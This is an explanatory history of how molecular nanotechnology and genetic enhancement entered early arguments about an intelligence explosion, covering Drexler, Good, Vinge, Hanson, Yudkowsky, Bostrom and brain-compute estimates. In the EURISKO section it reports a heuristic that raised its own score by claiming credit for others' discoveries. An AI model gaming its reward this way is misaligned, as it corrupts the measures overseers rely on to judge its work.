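# Nanotechnology and genetic engineering in early arguments about runaway intelligence

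## The technologies, the people and the idea of a runaway

Between the mid-1980s and about 2000, a handful of American futurists argued that technology would soon produce minds more intelligent than any human, and that the change would come too fast for people to control. Their case drew on artificial intelligence, molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of objects by machines that place atoms or molecules in exact positions) and genetic engineering (the deliberate rewriting of an organism's DNA). The main figures were Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularized nanotechnology; Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist in San Diego; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor; Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing on the subject as a teenager. They disagreed about many things, including whether to view the prospect with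 hope or dread.

### Machines that build with atoms

In a talk at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, which is the idea behind nanotechnology in its simplest form. He knew of no law of physics that forbade it. The talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), half-jokingly suggested a method. An operator would use mechanical hands a quarter of normal size to make quarter-size tools and a still smaller pair of hands, then repeat the process, making ten sets at each stage, until a billion tiny factories were drilling and stamping in parallel. Feynman suspected that by the time this worked, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything anyway.

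Feynman also connected small parts with thinking machines. The computers of 1959 filled rooms and could not recognise a face, which a human brain does at once with far more elements in far less space. With millions of times as many elements, he said, computers "could make judgments", and could pick a better method of calculation than the one their programmers gave them. Built from the components of the day, such a machine might be as big as the Pentagon, and slow, because signals could not cross it faster than light, so the parts had to shrink. He did not suggest that such a machine would design its own successor.

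Drexler started from the molecular machines, most of them proteins, that living cells already contain. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed that engineers who learned to design new proteins could use them to build machinery that positions reactive chemical groups with atomic precision. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, lists this paper as the first description of flexible molecular manufacturing.

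Five years later, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler laid out the proposal for general readers as a sequence of steps. His model was the ribosome, the part of a cell that links amino acids into a protein in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Engineers would first design protein machines that could join a wider range of molecules than a ribosome does. Since proteins cook when heated and fail when dried, engineers would then use these machines to build tougher ones out of ceramic, metal or diamond. The last step is the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that holds a workpiece and brings small molecules up against chosen spots so that they bond, one after another, until the structure is complete. Drexler wrote that assemblers could build almost anything that natural law permits, "including more assemblers". He expected them to spread across the world within ten to fifty years,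 between 1996 and 2036.

Others often dropped the word "almost" when they retold this. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in Drexler's book only in a section heading, and he stated elsewhere in the book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. He argued that assemblers were feasible because molecular machines already perform basic functions in cells, and engineers can combine parts that perform basic functions into complex machines. Both facts are well established, but he was inferring from them that a dry, rigid machine could build things out of diamond, and chemists later attacked that inference.

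### What genetic engineers could do

Drexler describes genetic engineering as the first stage of nanotechnology. By the mid-1980s, machines could string together short pieces of DNA in any order an engineer chose. Enzymes from bacteria cut DNA at particular sequences, other enzymes spliced the pieces, and bacteria carrying the finished gene made the protein it coded for. The drug company Eli Lilly was already selling human insulin made this way, and other bacteria produced human growth hormone and an enzyme used to make cheese.

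During the 1990s researchers applied the technique to larger organisms. In 1990, in the first approved trial of gene therapy, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health treated a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder by adding working copies of the gene she lacked to her blood cells. A genetically modified tomato reached American shops in 1994, and Scottish researchers cloned a sheep in 1996. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, announced a working draft of the human DNA sequence in 2000. These were real advances, but the methods were still crude. The modified viruses that carried genes into human cells inserted them at more or less unpredictable places, and nobody could yet say which common genetic differences made some people cleverer than others.

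Advocates of nanotechnology wanted to distinguish it from biotechnology, even though one field was supposed to lead to the other. In the early 1990s, the Foresight Institute described biotechnology as a further stage in the domestication of living things, because it inserts new genes, while breeders could only select among existing ones. Molecular nanotechnology, in this account, would also use molecular machinery but would not alter life, so it would be an alternative to biotechnology or a replacement for it. The distinction matters to the argument about intelligence because genetic engineering could change existing brains within biological limits, whereas advocates expected nanotechnology to provide a new material for building minds from scratch.

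### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a runaway is older than either technology. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), traced a precursor to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann argued in 1949 that automata below a certain complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that may become "explosive". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied a similar idea to intelligence. By 1959 he was writing that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

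The most widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

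"Unquestionably" is too strong. The definition implies that the machine is a better designer than any human engineer, but not that it can design something better than itself, or that the second improvement arrives as quickly as the first. The argument also doesn't mention materials, and would apply equally to a machine made of transistors, living neurons or diamond rods. Good guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, that its designers would need to understand the brain or human thought better than anyone did in 1965, and that it would more probably than not exist before the twentieth century ended.

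### Vinge's Singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) connected Good's argument to the technologies of his day. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways such intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair should count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

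Vinge was confident partly because there were several routes, so one could fail and another still succeed, but he gave them very unequal attention. He grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, by which he meant raising human intelligence instead of building an artificial mind. He thought this "a much easier road" than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed several projects, including chess tournaments for human-computer teams and better use of the internet, and he thought the internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. But in a lightly revised text, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite"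 with all the aggression that evolution had left in them. He gave biology a single sentence in the list and named no gene or method by which it might raise human intelligence. In a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) no longer listed biology separately and treated it as one possible form of intelligence amplification.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between about 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge took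 that possibility seriously and said that, if it was right, the Singularity might never happen.

Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" once greater-than-human minds appeared. He explained its speed by comparing ways of solving problems. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, which takes generations. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Greater-than-human minds would run simulations faster still, and could use them to create even more intelligent minds, on a shorter time scale each time. He called the moment when such minds appear the Singularity, because existing models and human forecasts would fail at that point. He added that people could not expect to confine such minds, and that competition would defeat any attempt to ban them.

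Von Neumann had used the word "singularity" before Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching some "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without them "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

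Vinge's aside implies that no invention, however powerful, produces a runaway unless it produces better inventors. Suppose assemblers made goods nearly free but the people using them stayed as clever as they are now. There would be enormous wealth and many new devices, but the same human minds would have to understand the devices, find uses for them and invent the next ones, at human speed. Vinge referred at this point to the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) forecast an end to progress, and noted that Stent himself named transhuman intelligence as something that would break the forecast. The need for better inventors explains why nanotechnology, which Vinge admired, is missing from his four routes.

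Ten years on he gave the glut a mechanism. In notes from 2003, printed in a later edition of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he said that he had left out the strongest argument against himself, which was that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never manage to organise it. He offered a half-serious law in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, $E$, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, $H$:

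$$E_{\max} \propto \log H$$

If that held, every tenfold gain in hardware would add the same fixed step to what software could do, and computers would multiply without waking up. He still kept his predicted dates. The notes also distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which the shift to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more. He thought only a soft takeoff would leave much room for planning.

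### Where the ideas met

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology. The institute published books and held conferences, and Drexler also took its message abroad. In the spring of 1990 he toured Japanese laboratories for eight days, and the Japanese trade ministry organised a symposium around the visit. He was still the institute's chairman when *Scientific American* published his *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001), but he no longer has any connection with the institute.

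The Extropians were a looser and more argumentative group. They took their name from "extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy, and favoured longer lives, enhanced minds and as little government as possible. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine in 1988, and their mailing list opened in 1991. According to lukeprog, the list carried hundreds of discussions of ideas that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private, so it is hard to establish who thought of what. A history based on published books and essays probably gives their authors too much credit.

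Yudkowsky was a regular on the list. In 2000 he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to try to start the intelligence explosion Good had described. It set out to build what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program that is less able than a human at first but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. The same year Joy published an essay in *Wired* urging researchers to give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

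### Cause, destroyer or product

People in these circles tended to discuss nanotechnology, genetics and superintelligence together, and in doing so they conflated three claims. The first is that nanotechnology or genetics will produce higher intelligence by supplying faster computers or better brains. The second is that they may destroy humanity before any higher intelligence arrives. The third is that a superintelligence will invent them because humans were too slow to do so.

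All three claims appear in the first chapter of Drexler's book. He says that assemblers will make computers much smaller and faster, and that nanotechnology can help mind emerge in machines. He warns that waiting to see whether assemblers work could "perhaps end life on Earth". He also expects advances in computer-aided design to speed the development of molecular tools, which is a mild form of the claim that clever machines produce nanotechnology. Better computers help to design better molecular tools, which in turn help to make better computers, so one can see how the claims ran together.

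The three claims still need different evidence. The destroyer claim doesn't require superintelligence, so someone who thinks Good's intelligence explosion is impossible can consistently believe it. Vinge listed catastrophe among the reasons the Singularity might never happen. The other two claims differ in what slow progress on molecular machines implies. If superintelligence depends on these machines, slow progress in chemistry is a reason to expect it late. But if a superintelligence will be what builds them, decades of failure to make an assembler are almost no evidence about when superintelligence will appear.

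## Molecular machines as a source of faster computers and faster engineering

In "Thinking Machines", the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that nanotechnology would bring about higher intelligence. He started with software that could design things, added computers that only assemblers could build, and ended with a burst of invention that would stop when technology reached the limits set by the laws of physics. The argument didn't require a machine to be conscious or to pass for a person.

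### Software as an engineer

Drexler divided AI into technical and social kinds. Technical AI deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering and science. Social AI deals with human minds and leads towards machines that pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through text conversation. He thought technical AI would do more to speed up technology and might be easier to build, because an engineering program only has to find designs that work, while a machine that imitates people has to reproduce human knowledge and ways of thinking.

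He seems to have been wrong about which was easier. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a character. The judges took the program for the human 73 per cent of the time. No program could then take a new machine from specification to working prototype without people. But his argument does not depend on which came first, because a program with no social skill could speed up engineering if it designed well.

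Engineers in the mid-1980s already used programs that calculated how a part would respond to heat and stress, and "silicon compilers" that turned a description of a chip's function into a detailed layout. These programs did not learn from one design to the next. Drexler cited an exception, EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and colleagues developed at Stanford. EURISKO worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some picked a topic, some suggested what to try, and others judged the results. The program could also apply heuristics to heuristics, proposing new ones, scoring them and dropping the poor ones, which gave it a rudimentary way to improve its own methods. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, still called it the best existing example of a seed AI.

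EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller TCS, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under about 200 pages of rules on cost and performance. Lenat gave EURISKO the rules and a program that simulated battles. Overnight, EURISKO designed fleets, ran them against each other and learned from the results. In the morning, Lenat weeded out the bad designs and guided the program. Their odd-looking fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different fleet won in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program about 40.

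That makes EURISKO a good example of a person and a program designing together, but a weaker example of automated engineering. Its simulator contained the same rules as the tournament, so a fleet that won in simulation was very likely to win for real. Engineers seldom have that advantage, since an engine can pass every simulated test and then crack. Self-improvement also caused trouble when one heuristic rose to the top score by assigning itself part of the credit for every valuable discovery, and Lenat had to add rules to remove heuristics of this kind. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Cyc had been under way for more than a decade when Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, thought it unlikely to convince anyone who doubted that superintelligence was near.

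### A millionfold faster than neurons

Drexler expected assemblers to make faster computers. Chipmakers lay down flat patterns on silicon by methods that leave molecular-scale flaws, whereas assemblers would build circuits in three dimensions with every atom in place. Even a mechanical computer with moving parts a few atoms wide would then be faster than the electronic machines of 1986, because its signals, though about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, would travel only a millionth as far.

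Drexler estimated the speed of an artificial mind by comparing electronics with nerves. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to respond, and an electronic switch can respond in trillionths of a second, perhaps a billion times faster. But signals also have to travel through the brain. Nerve impulses travel at up to about 100 metres a second, and electrical signals in a wire travel at close to the speed of light ($3 \times 10^8$ metres a second), roughly a million times faster. Because signal travel limits the speedup more than switching does, Drexler took a million as his estimate.

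He thought the true figure might be higher. He suggested that engineers might copy the brain's structure without fully understanding it, and that the resulting device would fit into less than a cubic centimetre. The brain takes up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, so distances inside the device would be about eleven times shorter, and it would run more than ten million times faster than a brain. Heat was the obstacle, so he described what he called a conservative design, which ran a million times faster than a brain and gave off a million times as much heat.

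This was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of channels lined with circuits. Water would enter at the top under high pressure and leave at the bottom close to boiling, at three tons a minute. The block would draw 15 megawatts, which is the brain's consumption of about 15 watts multiplied by a million. The plumbing is consistent, since 50 kilograms of water a second would carry off 15 megawatts if it warmed by about 72 degrees Celsius. Drexler then worked out what the block could do in ten seconds:

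$$10\ \text{s} \times 10^6 = 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 347\ \text{days of 8 hours}$$

In ten seconds, the block would do about a year of an engineer's work, and in an hour it would do more than three centuries of it. Ten seconds would use about 42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about four dollars at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

The argument is weakest where it moves from signal speed to engineering. The estimate of how fast a brain-like device would run assumes that someone has built one and that it thinks like an engineer, without explaining how to organise it. Drexler admitted that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, is more complicated than a switch because it changes as the brain learns. To address this, he proposed giving each artificial synapse its own tiny computer and an assembler to rebuild it.

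Engineers also have to build and test what they design. If a project takes nine months to design and one month to build and test, it will still take a month even if the design work goes a million times faster. Drexler recognized this problem and answered that engineers run so many experiments because ordinary materials are unpredictable, whereas parts with every atom in place would behave as calculated. Where tests were still necessary, he said, assemblers would build the apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. But this would work only if assemblers already existed and worked well, so it doesn't explain how a fast mind would get through the experiments needed to invent them.

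Six years later, in *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler supported the general claim with detailed engineering estimates. He analysed computers made of sliding rods that block or release one another. Such machines would be slower than the best electronics, but he could calculate their behaviour with more confidence. A processor equivalent to a million transistors would fit in a cube 400 nanometres on a side, execute a billion instructions a second and use about 60 billionths of a watt. That is more than $10^{16}$ instructions a second for each watt. He also calculated that coolant could remove 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre, which would allow $10^{21}$ instructions a second in that volume. All these estimates depend on machinery whose chemistry was disputed then and still is.

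### From design tools to a plateau

Drexler added AI to the loop from his first chapter, in which computers and molecular tools improve each other. Assemblers would build faster computers, and AI running on those computers would design better machines and computers. He expected automated engineering to surpass human engineers at some point, perhaps before assemblers existed. Once assembler-built AI was at work, he expected technology to advance greatly in a short time.

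Drexler expected the leap to end on what he called a "lofty plateau", when each field reached the limits of natural law. A cable can't be stronger than its chemical bonds allow, for example, and a signal can't travel faster than light. Because he could calculate many of these limits in advance, he thought he could say a good deal about what would come after the leap, unlike a forecaster facing Vinge's Singularity, who can say nothing about what follows it.

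Drexler also had a reason to expect the leap to start abruptly. People usually need time to learn what to do with an invention. Engineers at Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and eleven years passed before anyone put a whole circuit on one chip. Drexler thought engineers could do much of this work before assemblers existed, because the relevant physics was already known and they could design molecular machines in simulation. He called this design-ahead. Plans for nanocomputers and better assemblers would be ready when the first good assembler arrived, leaving almost no delay between invention and use.

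Some of this has come true. In a letter at the front of *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) reported that computer power had grown 10,000-fold since 1986, which allowed larger and more accurate models of molecules, and that researchers had designed and simulated advanced molecular machines. Nobody had built them. A stock of untested designs would produce a jump only if most of them worked on the first or second attempt, and there is still no assembler to test them with.

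### Hanson's objection

In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson, who calls Drexler one of his heroes, reviewed Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, which described a new industrial revolution unfolding at "Internet speeds". Hanson agreed that physical law permits factories vastly better than today's, but pointed out that this does not show how long they would take to develop. Drexler's calculations would be equally correct if technology took a few more centuries to reach those limits at its present rate of improvement, or millennia at a tenth of that rate. Hanson noted that although jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or so, it hardly followed that the first country with any industry would conquer the world.

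Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation* the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology, with no noticeable acceleration, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. A straight-line calculation from his percentages gives a little less, between 63 and 243 years, but the percentages were guesses and he asked for better ones. A reader replied that his estimate might be right if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed things up. A straight-line estimate leaves out that speedup, which Drexler had relied on in 1986. Hanson wrote that Drexler gave no argument for suddenness beyond the speed of the finished technology. This may be fair to the later book, but *Engines of Creation* had two more arguments, design-ahead and the loop through AI.

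Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated this in November 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked why computers had never let one group pull far ahead of the rest of the world, although people use computers to design better computers. He attributed this to the supply chain. A team that writes better software still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company, and it can't improve either. A molecular factory that could build solar cells, and use atoms from its surroundings as spare parts, would need far fewer suppliers, so a single group could use each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky called such systems "self-swallowing" and argued that races between them would be less stable.

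Even so, he was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually. A machine might at first make a quarter of its own parts, then half, then nine-tenths, with several countries at similar stages. His main reason was the difficulty of debugging. He thought Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were all properly conservative except one, that any part that failed would fail visibly, at once and without side effects. He observed that programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make the bits do what people want. This is a serious objection to design-ahead, because specifying where every atom goes doesn't guarantee that a system with billions of parts will work.

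Hanson replied with "Dreams of Autarky", an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists habitually imagine small self-sufficient units and forget how much modern production depends on trade. To put a whole factory into one device, an engineer would have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery as well as assembly, and Hanson thought this required AI far beyond anything then available. If he was right, Drexler's loop has a gap, because the assemblers that were supposed to provide the hardware for advanced AI would need advanced AI before they could do so on their own.

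Yudkowsky granted in the discussion that automation would probably increase gradually, with operators looking after larger and larger systems until some needed no operators at all. Hanson added that automation need not make production local, because different groups could automate different stages and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky countered that a typical computer does hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialists. That was a reasonable observation in 2008, but cloud computing has since made it a poor one, and people now routinely use AI programs that run in data centres hundreds of kilometres away.

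### Brute force on nanocomputers

Yudkowsky's main worry about nanotechnology in 2008 was the computer hardware it would give to other projects. Suppose several countries with mature nanotechnology were racing to run human minds on computers, and one succeeded a day before the rest. The researchers it had copied might run at 10,000 times human speed, do more than a year's work in the first hour, and use that time to make themselves ten times faster. If a country succeeded while computers were still slow, the first such minds might run at a hundredth of human speed and give nobody an advantage. The size of the jump would depend on how much computing power was unused when the software first worked.

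Yudkowsky did not believe the details of this story. He wrote that he would instead expect somebody to "brute-force" an AI on nanocomputers without making it safe, and the world to end soon afterwards. Nine years earlier, in 1999, he had proposed something very similar as a rescue plan. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology to enable a war that would kill everyone. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested designing a seed AI in advance that would need the power of nanocomputers. His group would run it when nanocomputers went on sale, which he expected to happen soon after the breakthrough. He called this the "single most effective strategy" for that case.

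Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI with enough computing power might make up for its lack of insight through search, and improve itself in this clumsy way until it reached human intelligence. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but Yudkowsky believed that it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. He inferred that it was about a billionth as smart as Kasparov and had won by sheer quantity. He admitted that whether anyone can brute-force human intelligence was an open question, but thought that evolution's success in producing it made the attempt worthwhile.

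The chess comparison supports his argument less than he wanted. Chess, like Lenat's war game, has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can search blindly and still identify good results. A program that rewrites itself has no such clear test of success. If it can't distinguish real improvements from changes that only look like improvements, a wider search will turn up more of both. EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic is an early example of this problem. The proposal was also in tension with the rest of his plan, in which he denied that AI was a matter of a few simple principles and a lot of hardware.

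### The chips that came instead

Bostrom made a forecast in which assemblers had almost no part. He mentioned molecular nanotechnology in one line of a note, as something to consider in the longer term, and asked when ordinary computers would match the brain. For an upper estimate he counted signals. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry around 100 signals a second, and he allowed five bits for each signal:

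$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^3) \times 10^2 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations a second. His lower estimate of $10^{14}$ came from Moravec, who had worked out how much computing a robot needs to do the job of the retina and scaled that up to the whole brain.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. If the power of chips kept doubling every year or two, as Moore's law describes, computers would reach the lower figure after six doublings, between 2004 and 2008, and the upper one after about sixteen, between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom expected the silicon technology of his day to reach its physical limit in about 2007. He listed possible ways past that limit, including more layers, new materials, many processors working in parallel, and extreme ultraviolet light.

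Bostrom was right about hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, as he noted in a postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the upper one in 2018. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have hardware to match the brain in the 2020s, and this forecast has held up too. By Moravec's measure, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia began selling in January 2025 for about $2,000 is powerful enough.

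Manufacturers did this by lithography. They shine light through or off a patterned mask onto a coated disc of silicon, etch the pattern, add material and repeat, dozens of times. By 2006 the parts were so small that Drexler could fairly write that microelectronics had become nanoelectronics, but there is still no machine that picks up atoms and puts them in chosen places. Manufacturers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light around 2019. The supply chain looks much more like Hanson's economy than a self-sufficient factory. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines, with mirrors and lasers from specialists in Germany. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to make most of the leading AI chips, which American companies design.

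Assemblers haven't appeared. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, cited an evaluation of thirty-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler came last, having predicted complete assemblers and uploaded minds by 2026. The claim is second-hand, but it fits the range he gave in 1986, which ended in 2036 at the latest.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain have changed less than computers have. In 2004 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, put it at between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways of making the estimate. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, given the right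 software, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed.

| Brain estimate or machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, scaled up from the retina (Moravec) | $10^{14}$ |
| Brain, counting every synapse (Bostrom) | $10^{17}$ |
| Brain, more likely than not enough (Carlsmith) | $10^{15}$ |
| Fastest supercomputer, 1997 | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Blue Gene/L, 2005 | $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
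| Summit, 2018 | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| One Nvidia B200 chip for AI, 2025 | about $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| El Capitan, fastest supercomputer in November 2025 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ |

The B200 figure is for low-precision arithmetic and the supercomputer figures are for high-precision arithmetic, so severalfold differences between rows mean little. But by Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip now does as much raw computing as a brain, and El Capitan does as much as nearly two thousand brains.

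AI made no dramatic advance when Blue Gene/L crossed Moravec's line, and Drexler wrote a year later that machine intelligence still needed new ideas. One reason is that these estimates cover the computing needed to run a mind but not the computing needed to produce one. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A machine performing $10^{15}$ operations a second would have needed over six hundred years. Bostrom also misjudged the software. He thought backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. It is now used to train the largest models, which have hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. The principles turned out to be fairly simple and the hardware requirement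 enormous, which is closer to Yudkowsky's fallback than to his main plan.

A B200 uses about a kilowatt, so the 15 megawatts for Drexler's sapphire block would run about 15,000 of them, ignoring cooling and networking. Together they would perform about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, or the work of 30,000 brains on Carlsmith's figure. Drexler hoped his block would do the work of a million. The chips described in *Nanosystems* would be several thousand times more efficient than the B200.

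The block remains far faster than anything that exists. Spreading thirty thousand brains' worth of computing over thousands of chips does not make one brain think 30,000 times faster. Because of heat, chipmakers stopped making processors run much faster in the mid-2000s and added more of them instead. Commercial language models usually write tens or hundreds of times faster than a person types, and a company can run many copies at once. Running many copies helps with work that many people could share, but much less with a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. A single engineer living through a year in ten seconds would be doing that kind of reasoning.

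## Raising human intelligence through genetics

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Only biology did not depend on better computer hardware, so it would remain open if chips stopped improving. He cited a fictional example of rapid biological change, Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), in which a biologist engineers his own white blood cells until they can think, and enormous changes follow within hours. The enhancement that geneticists discussed in the 1990s would have been much slower, because it would have given better brains to children, who would then have had to grow up.

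### Designer children and a cleverer mouse

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton University, described where genetic enhancement might lead in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He expected parents rather than governments to drive it. Clinics would begin by preventing inherited diseases, and parents who already paid for private schools would later pay to give their children talents. In a scenario set in 2350, about a tenth of Americans belong to a class he called the GenRich, whose families have added synthetic genes over many generations. The GenRich run business, the media and science, while the unenhanced "Naturals" do low-paid work, and the two groups are becoming separate species. In his epilogue, set much further ahead, the descendants of the enhanced differ from us as much as we differ from worms. Silver did not know which genes the clinics would use.

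Two years later a team led by his Princeton colleague Joe Tsien found one that worked in mice. Their paper, *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (Tang and colleagues, 1999), concerned the NMDA receptor, a channel in the synapses between neurons. It opens only if a signal arrives while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then flows in and strengthens the connection, which is one way a brain learns that two things go together. In young animals, many of these receptors contain a part called NR2B, which keeps the channel open longer than NR2A, the part more common in adults. Tang and colleagues reasoned that extra NR2B would let adult mice connect events further apart in time.

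They injected additional copies of the NR2B gene into fertilised mouse eggs, with a genetic switch that confined its activity mostly to the forebrain, and compared the resulting mice with normal ones. In slices of brain tissue, the altered synapses strengthened more after stimulation. To test memory, the team let each mouse explore two objects for five minutes and later replaced one of them. After an hour, both groups spent more time on the new object, which showed that they remembered the old one. After one day and after three days, only the altered mice remembered it, and after a week neither group did. The altered mice also had longer-lasting memories of a place or a tone that had preceded an electric shock, and they stopped fearing it sooner when the shocks ceased. They needed fewer sessions to learn the position of a platform hidden underwater in a pool, though normal mice caught up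 with more training.

Tang and colleagues concluded that genetic enhancement of intelligence and memory in mammals was feasible. The evidence for better memory was strong, because the mice did better on several different tests and had not simply become more fearful. The claim about intelligence went further than the evidence, because the mice learned ordinary mouse tasks faster but no experiment showed them solving a kind of problem that a normal mouse could never solve.

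### One generation at a time

If genes can make people more intelligent, some of those people will become geneticists and find better ways to enhance the next generation. This is Good's argument with embryos in place of machines, but each round takes decades. If a clinic produced the first enhanced children today, they could begin original research in about 25 years at the earliest, and the children they enhanced would need another 25. In the first 25 years, computing power that doubled every two years would grow nearly 6,000-fold ($2^{12.5}$). The same delay would apply to any plan to use enhanced humans as a safeguard against AI.

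Greater intelligence would not much shorten the wait for a new generation to grow up. Researchers need adults who carry a gene to learn how it affects adult intelligence, and even a brilliant geneticist would have to wait for them. Gene therapy for adults would avoid this wait, but it would have to reach billions of neurons in a brain that has finished growing. No one has used gene therapy to raise a healthy adult's intelligence.

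### Algernon's Law

Evolution has had much longer to work on the human brain than any geneticist. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, argued that it had left no easy improvements undone. His law states that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. *Sites* (1996), the mailing-list post in which he announced the essay, omits the word "major", which makes the claim considerably stronger. The law's name comes from Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which surgery makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for a short time.

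The argument is that any single mutation that could occur in humans has probably occurred many times over many thousands of years. If one of them had made its carriers much more intelligent without any drawback, those carriers would have had more surviving children, and by now everyone would have it. So any single mutation that would greatly raise intelligence, and that people don't already have, must have some drawback.

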